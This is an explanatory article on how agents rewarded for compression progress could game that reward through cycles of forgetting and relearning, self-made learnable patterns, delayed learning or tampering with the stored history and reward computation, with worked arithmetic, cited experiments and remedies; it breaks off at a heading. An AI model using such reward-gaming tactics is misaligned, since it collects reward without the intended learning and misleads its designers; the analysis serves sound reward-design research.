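# How agents can game rewards for compression progress: forgetting, manufactured patterns and tampering

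## What a compression-progress reward pays for

An agent receives a compression-progress reward when its own model gets better at compressing what the agent has observed. The reward is used in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more of a numerical reward. Usually the task supplies the reward, such as points in a game or a single reward at the exit of a maze. Such rewards can be rare, and an agent that has never reached the exit has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore add an intrinsic reward, computed from the agent's own learning, which gives it a reason to explore in the meantime.

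Compression progress is one of the oldest candidates for that role. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued for versions of it since 1991, and sees the same drive behind human curiosity, science, music and jokes. But an agent may find ways to increase the reward without learning anything useful. How it might do so depends on how compression progress is defined, beginning with what it means for a model to compress anything.

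### Prediction and code length

Lossless compression rewrites data in fewer bits so that a decoder can restore the original exactly. It gives short codes to likely events and long codes to unlikely ones, using probabilities supplied by a predictor. An event to which the predictor assigned probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so an event with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/8 takes three, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The code length of a whole sequence is the sum of these individual code lengths, so good prediction makes it shorter. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) sets out this sum for language models, where each probability takes into account everything that came before.

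Arithmetic coding turns a predictor's probabilities into a string of bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the four letters "AIXI". The coder starts with the range from 0 to 1 and gives each possible letter a slice as wide as its probability. The letter A has probability 0.45, so the coder keeps the slice from 0 to 0.45. Within that slice, the letter I takes up 60 percent, and the coder keeps the part from 0.09 to 0.36. After two more letters, it writes down a binary fraction that identifies the remaining slice, for which seven bits are enough. A decoder with the same predictor repeats the divisions to recover the letters. Good predictions leave a wider final slice, which takes fewer bits to identify.

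How much this saves depends on the data. In the same paper, Chinchilla 70B, a large language model, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia text to 8.3 percent of its original size, while the common file compressor gzip reached 32.3 percent. With random data, Chinchilla's output was 100.8 percent of the original size. The saving also depends heavily on whether code length includes the compressor, which the decoder needs too. The 8.3 percent excludes the model. When Delétang and colleagues add its 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, the total is about 140 times the size of the original text.

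### Schmidhuber's definition

The standard statement of the theory is in an appendix to Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008; current text April 2009). There the compressor is a program that reproduces the agent's history, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far. The simplest measure of its performance, C, is the program's length in bits. Schmidhuber's later overview, *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, counts in that length both the bits that specify the predictor and the bits that record where the history departed from its predictions. A program that just stores the whole history word for word therefore earns no credit, because it saves no bits.

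The compressed length cannot fall below the length of the shortest program that outputs the history, which is called the history's Kolmogorov complexity. No general method can compute that number, and a practical compressor may stay far above it. Schmidhuber gives the example of the decimals of π. A short program generates all of them, but a statistical learner that guesses the next digit from a limited window of earlier ones does no better than chance, so what counts as noise depends partly on the compressor.

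A variant of the measure adds the logarithm of the program's running time to its length, so saving one bit lowers the score as much as halving the running time. A program of 5,000 bits that runs for 2²⁰ steps (about a million) scores 5,020. One of 5,005 bits that runs for 2¹⁰ steps (about a thousand) scores 5,015 and counts as the better compressor, although it is longer. An agent can therefore make progress under this measure by speeding up a model without improving any of its predictions.

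The reward depends on the change in C and ignores its level:

reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

An agent might have a history of 8,000 readings from a lamp that is either on or off. The old compressor treats every reading as a coin flip and uses one bit for each, or 8,000 bits in total (its own description is short enough to ignore). Training then reveals that the lamp keeps its previous state 85 percent of the time. Encoding a reading that repeats the last one now takes about 0.23 bits and encoding a change takes about 2.7, which brings the readings to roughly 4,880 bits. If stating the rule takes another 120 bits, the new compressor uses 5,000 bits in all, and the agent receives a reward of 8,000 − 5,000 = 3,000. If the next round of training finds nothing further, the agent receives no reward, however well the compressor still performs.

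Schmidhuber states explicitly that both compressors must be tested on the same history. Suppose the reward instead compared one day's code length with the next day's. The compressor that has learned the 85 percent rule needs about 4,880 bits to encode 8,000 readings of the flickering lamp. If the agent switches the lamp off and watches it for another 8,000 readings, the same compressor needs only about 1,880. The agent would be rewarded for a saving of 3,000 bits, as large as the saving from the genuine discovery, even though the compressor has not changed. Testing both versions on one history removes this easy way to cheat, because the difference can then come only from the compressor.

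The main formula in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) puts the new compressor first in the subtraction, which, read literally, would give the agent a reward of −3,000 for its discovery. The algorithm in the same paper and the 2009 text both put the old compressor first, so a compressor that gets worse produces a negative reward. But Schmidhuber offers plain subtraction only as the most obvious choice and allows other ways of comparing the two numbers. Some of those don't penalize losses, so an agent could gain reward by repeatedly forgetting and relearning.

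### The loop of controller and compressor

The agent has two learning parts that run side by side. The controller chooses actions. At each time step it picks one on the basis of the history, observes the result, and collects whatever curiosity reward has arrived, which is often zero. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the controller so as to bring in more reward in future. Meanwhile the compressor goes through a slower cycle of its own:

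1. Keep the current compressor as the "old" one and take a snapshot of the history so far.
2. Measure the old compressor's code length on the snapshot.
3. Train on the snapshot, in the hope of getting a better compressor.
4. Measure the new compressor's code length on the same snapshot.
5. Send the difference to the controller as its reward.

Each measurement may take many time steps, so the reward can arrive long after the actions that led to it, and the controller's learning algorithm has to work out which actions those were. Measuring also takes more computation as the history grows. Schmidhuber concedes that the working systems up to 2010 estimated progress from only parts of the history, so the rule about testing on the whole history has mostly not been followed in practice.

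Training pushes the compressor only towards shorter codes. The controller does no compression itself and is trained to increase its reward, so any incentive to cheat lies with the controller. In the 2010 account, some of the controller's actions can even start the compressor's learning algorithm, so that the agent learns when to learn and what to learn. Schmidhuber's reason is that learning takes computing time, but the arrangement also gives the controller some influence over how its own reward is produced.

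Schmidhuber combines the curiosity reward with the external reward from the task, for example by adding the two, and then concentrates on the case where the external reward is zero. He justifies building curiosity in by assuming that, in realistic worlds, a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future and solve its tasks. He openly leaves aside the possibility that curiosity does harm and will "kill the cat". Under a plain sum, a controller will accept an external penalty of 2,000 for a 3,000-bit discovery, whether or not the discovery justifies the penalty.

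### Why pay for progress and not for error

Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, were rewarded for prediction error itself, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor will improve wherever it is currently wrong. This assumption was corrected a year later. Some errors never go away, because the source is random or the predictor is too weak to learn the pattern, and an agent rewarded for errors will stay where those errors occur.

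The standard illustration is the "noisy TV", a screen that shows pure noise. A sequence of fair coin flips illustrates the same point with easier arithmetic. Even a perfect predictor needs one bit for each flip, so an agent rewarded for its prediction error in bits earns a million bits for watching a million flips. An agent rewarded for compression progress earns only the bits it saves by improving its compressor. Suppose the compressor starts out assigning heads a probability of 90 percent. It then uses about 1.74 bits per flip on average. Once it learns that the coin is fair, it uses 1 bit per flip, which earns the agent a single reward of about 740 bits on a record of 1,000 flips. Further flips earn nothing, because the compressor cannot improve any more. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove more generally that the total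 reward for progress on a fixed source of data cannot exceed the difference between the model's starting code length and the source's entropy, the average number of bits that even the best predictor needs.

Rewarding low code length itself creates the opposite problem. An agent could earn a high reward by sitting in a dark room, where every observation is the same and compresses to almost nothing. Schmidhuber counts both the dark room and the noisy screen as boring because neither allows further progress. Data between these extremes remains attractive if it has a pattern that the compressor has not yet learned but can learn. Schmidhuber gives the example of a world where each red box holds a new, easily learnable geometric pattern and each blue box holds a generator of white noise. The best policy there is to open the next unopened red box.

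Experiments support much of this. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. The agents often did surprisingly well at games whose scores they never saw. The noise trap did not appear in the games, so the team created one by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although with enough training some agents still learned to find the exit reliably.

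Mittal and Gupta tested a learner that divided its training between 24 families of learnable grid puzzles and 8 families of pure noise. It spent 50.4 percent of its samples on noise when rewarded for prediction error, and 21.9 percent when rewarded for compression progress, measured on a hidden test set. Random choice would have spent 25 percent there. Final accuracy was 0.387 with compression progress, 0.376 with random choice and 0.338 with prediction error. The progress reward prevented the heavy sampling of noise seen with prediction error, but improved only slightly on random choice.

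Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested learning progress, a practical stand-in for compression progress that rewards the drop from the previous model's expected error to the current model's error. In one task, an agent explored the possible positions and speeds of a car in a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned random readings. Their method covered 76.5 percent of the possibilities without noise and 67.0 percent with it. A method that rewards prediction error in features tied to the agent's own actions fell from 90.9 percent to 12.8. But four of the six rival methods explored more than learning progress did without noise. The best rival under noise reached 61.0 percent, which is too close to 67.0 to show a clear difference, given five runs per method and a spread of nearly 15 points. The evidence that progress rewards resist noise is good,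 but it is much less clear that they improve exploration in general.

### What an agent could manipulate

Reward gaming is behaviour that collects a reward without producing what the designer meant to reward. An agent rewarded for prediction errors can do this by watching the noisy TV, which *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes as a "reward-hacking policy". Rewarding progress instead prevents this but leaves other ways to game the reward, because the controller might be able to influence everything that goes into the subtraction used to measure progress.

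An agent can game a compression-progress reward through the compressor, the data or the measurement. If the compressor can easily get worse and then recover, a reward that ignores losses will credit every recovery, so the agent can gain reward by repeatedly forgetting and relearning. The controller's actions decide what enters the history, and the same-data rule does not stop the agent from filling it with useless but learnable patterns, or with an encrypted stream to which it already holds the key. The agent could also tamper with the measurement by altering the stored history, the code that computes the two lengths, or the number that reaches the controller.

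## When forgetting and relearning pays

An agent benefits from forgetting only if it gains more reward by relearning than it loses by forgetting. Whether it does depends on how the reward counts losses and gains in compression, and a small example is enough to compare the possible reward rules. Suppose a compressor has learned a pattern in a fixed record of 1,000 symbols. It encodes the record in 200 bits with the pattern and in 1,000 bits without it. The controller can make the compressor forget the pattern, and ordinary training restores it. The agent repeats this cycle ten times, after which the compressor again encodes the record in 200 bits, as it did at the start.

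### Four rules of payment

A signed reward is the plain subtraction in Schmidhuber's definition, so a loss of 800 bits gives a reward of −800. A clipped reward replaces that −800 with zero. An absolute reward ignores the sign, so the same loss gives +800. A designer could also record the shortest code length reached so far, here 200 bits, and reward only shorter ones.

| Rule | Reward for forgetting | Reward for relearning | Total after ten cycles |
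|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | −800 | +800 | 0 |
| Clipped | 0 | +800 | 8,000 |
| Absolute | +800 | +800 | 16,000 |
| Best result so far | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The clipped and absolute totals have no ceiling. A hundred cycles would bring in 80,000 and 160,000 bits.

The rules also differ in how they treat an agent whose compressor loses the pattern by accident, perhaps while training on something else. A signed reward subtracts 800 bits for the loss and adds 800 for a full repair, so the agent has reason both to avoid the accident and to fix it. The penalty can also discourage useful learning. If the agent learns a new pattern that saves 500 bits but overwrites the old one, its net reward is -300 bits. Its controller then learns to avoid the new material, even if the old pattern no longer matters.

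With a clipped reward, the agent loses nothing for the accident and gains 800 bits for the repair, so it ends up with more reward than if nothing had gone wrong. Small fluctuations also add reward. If the code length alternates between 200 and 210 bits, the agent gains about 5,000 bits over 1,000 measurements, and its controller will learn to favour whatever makes training unstable.

An absolute reward credits the agent for forgetting, even before it relearns anything. This is useful for choosing what a learner should practise. In *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent learned to reach target positions at several levels of precision. Every 1,000 steps, it took a test of ten targets at each level. The curriculum compared the latest three scores with the three before them and divided the absolute difference of the two sums by six. A level where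 the score had dropped from 0.9 to 0.6 would get a value of 0.15, and one where it had risen from 0.5 to 0.6 would get 0.05. Training would then go first to the level that the agent was forgetting. This becomes a problem when the agent that forgets also receives the value as a reward.

Rewarding an agent only for beating its best result so far removes the gain from repeatedly forgetting and relearning, but it also removes most of the incentive to repair accidental losses. After the accident, the agent must recover all 800 bits before it receives any reward. If it then saved another 50 bits, it would be rewarded for only 50 bits of an 850-bit improvement.

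One-sided rules are still in use. *Phasor Agents* (2026), a study of learning in networks of oscillators, describes a compression-progress detector that compares the average prediction error in two adjacent time windows. If the error is lower in the later window, the detector emits a pulse that allows the network's connections to change. A rise in error triggers no opposite pulse. Because the two windows contain different data, easier input could also set off the detector without any learning. This is harmless as long as no part of the agent learns to cause the pulses, but a controller rewarded for each pulse could earn reward by forgetting and relearning, as it could under clipping.

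### Why signed rewards cancel

The signed total of zero does not depend on the numbers in the example. Let E(0) be the code length of the fixed record at the start and E(t) its code length after update t. The rewards for T updates then add up as follows:

[E(0) − E(1)] + [E(1) − E(2)] + … + [E(T−1) − E(T)] = E(0) − E(T)

The sum of the rewards telescopes: each intermediate code length is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the starting length minus the final length. An agent that goes from 1,000 bits to 200 earns 800 in total, whether it learns the pattern in one step or forgets and relearns it fifty times along the way. Because a code length cannot fall below some minimum, the total reward has an upper limit.

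Mittal and Gupta proved this with the proof checker Lean and identified the conditions it needs. Both measurements must use the same fixed loss function so that the terms match, and declines in performance must count as negative reward so that they can cancel the gains. If negative rewards are clipped to zero, a compressor that alternates between a good state and a bad one earns the difference in loss between them each time it returns to the good state. Its reward grows in proportion to the number of cycles, even though its performance does not improve overall.

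### The bicycle that went in circles

Reinforcement-learning researchers made the same error in the 1990s, in work unrelated to compression. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). An untrained agent rarely reaches such a goal by chance, so they added a reward for riding towards it, a technique known as reward shaping, but no penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). It collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

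Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions leading to a goal worth 100 points, where the agent loses 1 point per step. A designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. The agent now gains 2 points for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, so it gains 1 point per round trip, and with enough trips it earns more than the goal is worth. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every step back, the agent loses 2 points per round trip, as it did without the bonus.

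The general solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state of the world, and adds this reward to each move:

γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Here γ is the discount factor, the number by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Ng and colleagues proved that this addition never changes which behaviour is best, because it changes the long-run value of every action available in a state by the same amount, −Φ(old state). They also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lacked this form. The navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a current benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, use a similar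 signed reward. The agent's reward is the decrease in its distance to the goal, so it loses reward when the distance grows.

Signed compression progress on fixed data is also a difference of potentials if the state includes the compressor and the potential Φ is the negative of the code length. Without discounting (γ = 1), these differences sum to zero around any closed loop. The clipped reward sums to 800 around the loop of forgetting and relearning, so it can't be a difference of potentials for any Φ.

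But a progress reward, even a signed one, is not neutral in the theorem's sense. In an undiscounted task that ends, the theorem requires the potential to be zero in the final state. The agent would then receive a final reward equal to its remaining code length, which is 200 bits if it learned the pattern and 1,000 if it did not. An agent that learned would also have earned 800 bits for its progress, so both agents would total 1,000, and only the task's own reward would separate them. A compression-progress reward omits this final reward because it is meant to favour the agent that learned. It can therefore still draw an agent away from its task, though not by rewarding cycles of forgetting and relearning.

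### What discounting changes

Without discounting, a signed reward gives the agent no reason either to forget or to avoid forgetting. Ten cycles of forgetting and relearning earn a total of zero, the same as leaving the compressor alone. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, found the same indifference in a model of animals that receive reward for reducing needs such as hunger. An animal that stays healthy and one that nearly starves before recovering earn the same total if later rewards count in full and both animals start and finish in the same condition.

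Discounting makes forgetting and then relearning a net loss. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that forgets now and relearns one step later gets −800 + 0.99 × 800 = −8 bits. The loss grows the longer the compressor stays in the bad state, reaching about 76 bits if the agent relearns ten steps later.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gives the full discounted sum for a reward of the hunger type. The algebra is the same for code lengths on fixed data:

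total = E(0) − (1 − γ)[E(1) + γE(2) + … + γᵀ⁻²E(T−1)] − γᵀ⁻¹E(T)

Metoyer (2026) points out in a follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, that the weights on the later lengths add up to one. The total is therefore the starting length minus a weighted average of all later lengths. An agent does best by shortening the code as soon as it can and keeping it short, because any forgetting raises that average and so lowers the total.

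The plain difference has this protection because it omits the γ that Ng and colleagues put in front of the new potential. With their potential-based reward, forgetting earns 200 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −790 bits and relearning earns 1,000 − 0.99 × 200 = 802, for a discounted total of about 4. An agent that leaves the compressor alone for the same two steps also gets about 4. Under their formula, cycling and leaving the compressor alone earn the same total at any discount factor, while the plain difference makes cycling slightly worse.

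An agent may still learn a cycle that loses reward. The telescoping sum shows which behaviour would benefit the agent, but a learning algorithm can settle on a different one. Metoyer trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with an additional signed reward for relieving three artificial needs that grew over time. Picking up an object relieved one of them. When the needs grew quickly, agents in nine training runs learned to drop the key and pick it up repeatedly. Each pick-up brought an immediate reward, while the other two needs climbed to their maximum. The agents' discounted returns averaged −0.936, and the best of their 1,749 failed episodes reached −0.535. All 200 layouts that Metoyer checked had routes to the goal worth at least 0.966. In the follow-up, a free action that reset every need cut the number of successful runs from 20 out of 20 to 4, although the maximum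 reward per episode was the same with and without it.

### When the history grows

The record has been fixed so far, but in Schmidhuber's rule it grows at every step. Each reward compares both compressors on the same history, which includes the newest observation. The compressed length that ends one round is therefore not the one that starts the next, so the sum of rewards no longer telescopes cleanly. What follows is derived from the definition, not from experiments.

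Let C(t, s) be the number of bits that the compressor from time t needs for the history up to time s. The reward at time t+1 is then

C(t, t+1) − C(t+1, t+1)

The old compressor's length for the longer history is its length for the shorter one plus the bits it needs for the new observation. Call those extra bits a(t+1), the arrival cost. This step assumes that code lengths add up observation by observation, as they do when a predictor supplies the probabilities. The reward becomes

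C(t, t) + a(t+1) − C(t+1, t+1)

Now the C terms do cancel from one reward to the next, and the total over T steps is

a(1) + a(2) + … + a(T) − C(T, T) + C(0, 0)

The last term is a constant that the agent cannot influence. The reward thus equals the total code length of the observations, each measured on arrival, minus the final code length of the whole history. An agent can increase the reward by ending with a good compressor, as intended, but also by having a bad compressor whenever new data come in.

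In the running example, the agent forgets the pattern and loses 800 bits. It then observes 100 more symbols of the same kind, which brings the history to 1,100. The full history takes 1,100 bits to encode without the pattern and 220 with it, so relearning earns 880 bits and leaves the agent 80 ahead. If it had kept the pattern, it would have earned nothing from the same 100 symbols. The gain comes from the new symbols, each of which took 1 bit to encode on arrival instead of 0.2. The agent earned that difference when it relearned the pattern.

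The gain depends on how much new data arrives during the bad spells, not on the number of cycles. Ten cycles with 100 new symbols each yield a total of 800 bits, as does one cycle with 1,000 new symbols. An agent that cycles without new data gains nothing. This gap is therefore narrower than the one clipping opens, but an agent with a steady stream of observations can exploit it for as long as the stream lasts.

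The gap even brings back the noisy TV problem. Consider an agent whose compressor once expected a coin to land heads 90 percent of the time but has since learned that the coin is fair. The agent could restore the old expectation, watch 1,000 flips, and let the compressor relearn, for a net reward of about 740 bits. It would discover nothing new about the coin, because the reward comes from removing an error the agent itself put into the compressor.

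An agent that can decide when its compressor trains can exploit the formula without deliberately forgetting anything, because it receives more reward for learning later. Suppose it has not yet learned the original pattern. If it learns the pattern after 1,000 symbols, it receives 800 bits. If it waits until it has seen 2,000, it receives 1,600 bits, although it ends up with the same compressor.

Schmidhuber's stated objective adds up all future rewards until the end of the agent's life without discounting them, so it does not protect against this cycle of forgetting and relearning. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and one new symbol per step, the 880 bits for relearning arrive 100 steps after the loss and are worth only 322, so the cycle loses 478 bits overall. Under these assumptions, forgetting can increase the total discounted reward only while the history is shorter than about 1/(1 −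 γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10,000 for γ = 0.9999.

Another remedy is to divide each reward by the length of the history it was measured on. Forgetting then loses the agent 800/1,000 = 0.8 bits per symbol and relearning earns 880/1,100 = 0.8, so the gain disappears. This works because the new symbols resemble the old ones. If forgetting did more damage on the new data, say 4.8 bits per symbol, relearning would earn (800 + 480)/1,100, or about 1.16, for a net gain of 0.36. An agent that chooses its own data could look for such data each time it forgets. To repeat a gain of that size, however, it would need a new batch proportional to its entire history, so the amount of data required would grow quickly. Averaging also has a drawback, because a discovery that saves 0.8 bits per symbol now earns the same reward on a thousand symbols as on a million.

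A designer could instead keep a copy of the best compressor so far and test it on the current history. In the example, the stored copy encodes the 1,100 symbols in 220 bits. The relearned compressor does no better, so the agent gets no reward for recovering. This method requires storing and running an extra compressor and, like any best-so-far rule, gives the agent only a weak incentive to repair its compressor.

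### Losses that nobody charges

Telescoping also fails if a loss occurs between measurements. Each round of Schmidhuber's loop begins by measuring the current compressor afresh. This is safe in the algorithm as published, because each round starts with the compressor that the previous round produced. In a practical system, the compressor might keep training between rounds, or share parts with the controller and change when the controller changes. Suppose a round closes at 200 bits, the compressor then loses the pattern, and the next round opens at 1,000. Relearning the pattern is rewarded with 800 bits, and the loss goes unrecorded. Ten such rounds on the fixed record yield 8,000 bits, as much as under clipping, even though every reward was signed. To prevent this, the designer has to use the closing figure of 200 as the next opening figure, so that the reward includes any change in between.

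The end of an episode can create the same break. In Metoyer's experiments, the needs return to their starting level after each episode, and the agent is not penalized for the change. The 0.75 ceiling on the reward from satisfying needs therefore applies to each episode separately, and a thousand episodes could yield up to 750. The experiments were designed this way, but an agent whose compressor restarts with every episode could also be rewarded a thousand times for the same discovery.

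Forgetting may also affect data that the reward does not measure. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form of learning progress as the improvement in predicting the latest observation after the model trains on it. This reward ignores whether predictions of older observations get worse. If learning about one room overwrites what the model had learned about another, an agent can walk back and forth between them and earn reward in each. The paper's proposed method avoids this by freezing the predictor's weights while the agent learns to explore, but models that keep training during exploration can still be exploited this way.

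Penalizing a model for forgetting older data helps only if the penalty is large enough. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) rewards a language model for assigning a higher probability to a new passage, and subtracts a weighted penalty for forgetting, based on the average loss over all earlier passages. Suppose there are ten earlier passages of 200 bits each and the weight is one. If the model forgets one passage so that its loss rises by 800 bits, the average rises by 80, and so does the penalty. If that passage later returns as the new text, relearning it adds at least 800 to the reward. The weight would have to be at least ten to cancel this gain, and it would have to rise as the collection grew. A model could exploit the difference only if it could influence which passages return, for example by choosing its own reading.

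## How a learner comes to forget, and how forgetting can be prevented

An agent can gain reward from these cycles only if its controller can make the compressor worse. In Schmidhuber's design, the controller can't edit the compressor's parameters, but its actions determine what the compressor observes next. The controller may be able to seek out data that overwrite old knowledge, fill up a model of limited size, or trigger a reset. Schmidhuber recommends letting the controller's learning algorithm observe the compressor's current state, which would make it easier to learn which actions make the compressor worse.

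### Overwriting old knowledge

A neural network stores everything it learns in the same set of weights, so training on one task can damage its performance on another. Researchers call this catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) credits McCloskey and Cohen with first recognising it, in 1989.

A predictor with three weights is enough to show how forgetting happens. It has to learn a signal that is always +1 in the kitchen and always −1 in the cellar. Its prediction is the sum of two weights, one shared by both rooms and one specific to the current room. All three weights start at zero, and training splits every correction equally between the two in use.

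1. In the kitchen, the prediction is 0 and should be 1. Training raises the shared weight and the kitchen weight to 0.5 each.
2. In the cellar, the shared weight gives a prediction of 0.5, which should be −1. Training subtracts 0.75 from both weights in use, leaving the shared weight at −0.25 and the cellar weight at −0.75.
3. Back in the kitchen, the prediction is now −0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25. It was exactly 1 when the agent left.
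4. Training corrects the error of 0.75, and a clipped reward counts the correction as progress.

The kitchen weight didn't change while the agent was in the cellar, so all the damage came through the shared weight. If the agent keeps walking back and forth, its error on returning to the kitchen shrinks from 0.75 to 0.19 and then to 0.05, because the weights settle on values that suit both rooms. A predictor with only the shared weight instead swings between +1 and −1 for as long as the agent keeps walking, with an error of 2 on every return.

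Schmidhuber's compressor trains on a snapshot of the whole history, which would contain both rooms, so visiting the cellar need not make it forget the kitchen. The trick works on a compressor that trains mainly on recent data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model in this way on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition, one after another. As it learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that the first examples a network forgot were those it had learned most slowly.

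The choice of new data also matters. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a network facts about two groups of invented people and then trained it only on new people. Recall of both groups declined slowly when the new facts overlapped with both, but when they overlapped with only one, recall of the other collapsed before the network had learned the new facts. A simplified model explains the collapse much as the shared weight does above. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, training pushes the network's internal representations of both old and new facts in the same direction, which favours the new answers and hides the old ones. A controller looking for a sudden loss of recall would therefore do best with narrow, one-sided data.

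### Filling the model or resetting it

A network with no spare capacity has to overwrite something to learn. Marek and colleagues put the capacity of current language models at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. They trained a model of 6 million parameters on English text and then on Spanish, with a penalty for changing its earlier predictions. After a short initial training, the model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but after a very long one, it got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish.

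At those rates, a model with 6 million parameters holds 12 to 24 million bits, or at most 3 megabytes, which an agent could fill fairly easily. A model with 70 billion parameters holds 140 to 280 billion bits, so an agent would need an enormous amount of learnable data to force forgetting this way, unless the model was already nearly full.

An agent can reset its learner more quickly if the system has a built-in way to do so. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (Hwang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that stores its curiosity module, a small network that learns to predict one part of the environment, and starts a new one whenever its prediction error rises far enough above the recent average. This is meant to protect old knowledge, but a controller could trigger the switch by seeking out something surprising. The new module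 would be untrained, so the agent would receive progress reward for relearning familiar things, unless the system recognised the place and reloaded the old module.

### How fast forgotten knowledge returns

The faster a network relearns, the more cycles of forgetting and relearning an agent can complete in a given time. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about 100,000 invented people and then introduced 20,000 new ones. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 training steps. Even after the model had finished the new task, retraining it on half of the old questions brought accuracy on the other half back up to 96 percent. The model still stored most of the facts and had lost only the ability to use them.

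A full pass over half of the old questions takes a fair amount of compute, but in another of their tests ten examples were enough. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a language model trained to refuse harmful requests, initially scored 100 percent on a safety test. Its score fell to zero after training on ten examples of a different persona, then rose to about 99 percent after training on ten refusals.

Models relearn single facts less readily. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught a language model some invented facts, trained it on about 3,000 others, and then retaught it the first set. Relearning took about 18 percent fewer updates than learning facts the model had never seen. An agent relearning forgotten facts would therefore get through about 22 percent more material in the same training time than one learning new facts, a modest advantage. The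 model had only partly forgotten the facts, and a harsher treatment that removed the remaining difference between forgotten and new facts also wrecked the model, so the saving after complete forgetting is unknown.

Some recovery doesn't require the old data. In the experiment by Palit and colleagues, recall of the hidden facts partly returned while the network was still training on the new people alone, before a slower, lasting decline. *Reawakening knowledge* (2024) reports that large networks trained on a repeating sequence of tasks begin to recover each task before its data appear again. Under a clipped reward measured on the old data, the agent would gain reward from both kinds of recovery.

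Repeated relearning also leaves a network with less to regain. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, taught a network ten yes-or-no questions about images, adding one at a time while still practising the earlier ones. The training needed to restore an old task fell roughly as a power law with the number of times the network had retrained on it. By the last few rounds, the network hardly forgot the first task. Like the predictor with three weights, this network had enough capacity for every task. An agent that repeats the same cycle of forgetting and relearning on such a network should get less reward each time. To keep its reward up, it would need new interfering data or a model with no spare capacity.

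### Curiosity bonuses that come back

In several experiments, forgetting raised an agent's reward, although the reward was for novelty or prediction error and not for progress. Hwang and colleagues studied a common novelty bonus, the error of a network that learns to predict the output of a fixed random network. In the Atari game *Jamesbond*, every episode opens on the same screen, yet the bonus for that screen kept rising during training. As the agent survived longer, the predictor trained on more scenes between one opening and the next. *Never Forget* (2019) describes a similar effect in another curiosity method, where the bonus for known paths suddenly rose and the agent explored them again.

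To measure the damage from forgetting, Hwang and colleagues switched to a bonus based on visit counts, which they could shrink at a chosen rate to simulate forgetting. Without forgetting, the agent scored 0.6 in a maze of six rooms. When every count shrank by 0.1 percent per iteration, the agent scored close to zero. The shrinkage compounds, so a count loses 63 percent of its value over 1,000 iterations.

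Forgetting can also harm exploration when the bonus does not come back. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) calls this problem detachment and illustrates it with an agent that starts between two mazes. The agent explores half of the west maze, using up the novelty bonus there. By chance it then turns east and explores that maze completely. It has now forgotten how to reach the unexplored half of the west maze, and no bonus remains on the path to lead it back. Unlike the cycles above, in which the compressor forgets a pattern, this failure comes from the controller forgetting a route.

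One possible remedy is to let the bonus grow back, but Ecoffet and colleagues warn that the agent could then repeat the same fruitless process indefinitely. They instead keep an archive of promising places, and the agent returns to one of these before exploring further. Their method scored over 43,000 points on the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, almost four times the previous record. It also fixed a separate difficulty in returning to known places, so the score doesn't show how much of the earlier failure was due to detachment.

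None of these experiments shows an agent that learned to forget on purpose, and there appears to be no published case of one. The cycles were unplanned and arose from the order in which data reached the predictor. In one test by Hwang and colleagues, the bonus rose even though the agent moved at random. A learner can still be rewarded for forgetting it didn't intend. In a test by Mittal and Gupta, a learner that finished 0.072 worse than it started collected 1.417 under a clipped reward. Deliberate forgetting is so far only predicted from the reward arithmetic. It could be tested by training the same agent under clipped and signed rewards and comparing how often it seeks out interfering data.

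### Storing and replaying the history

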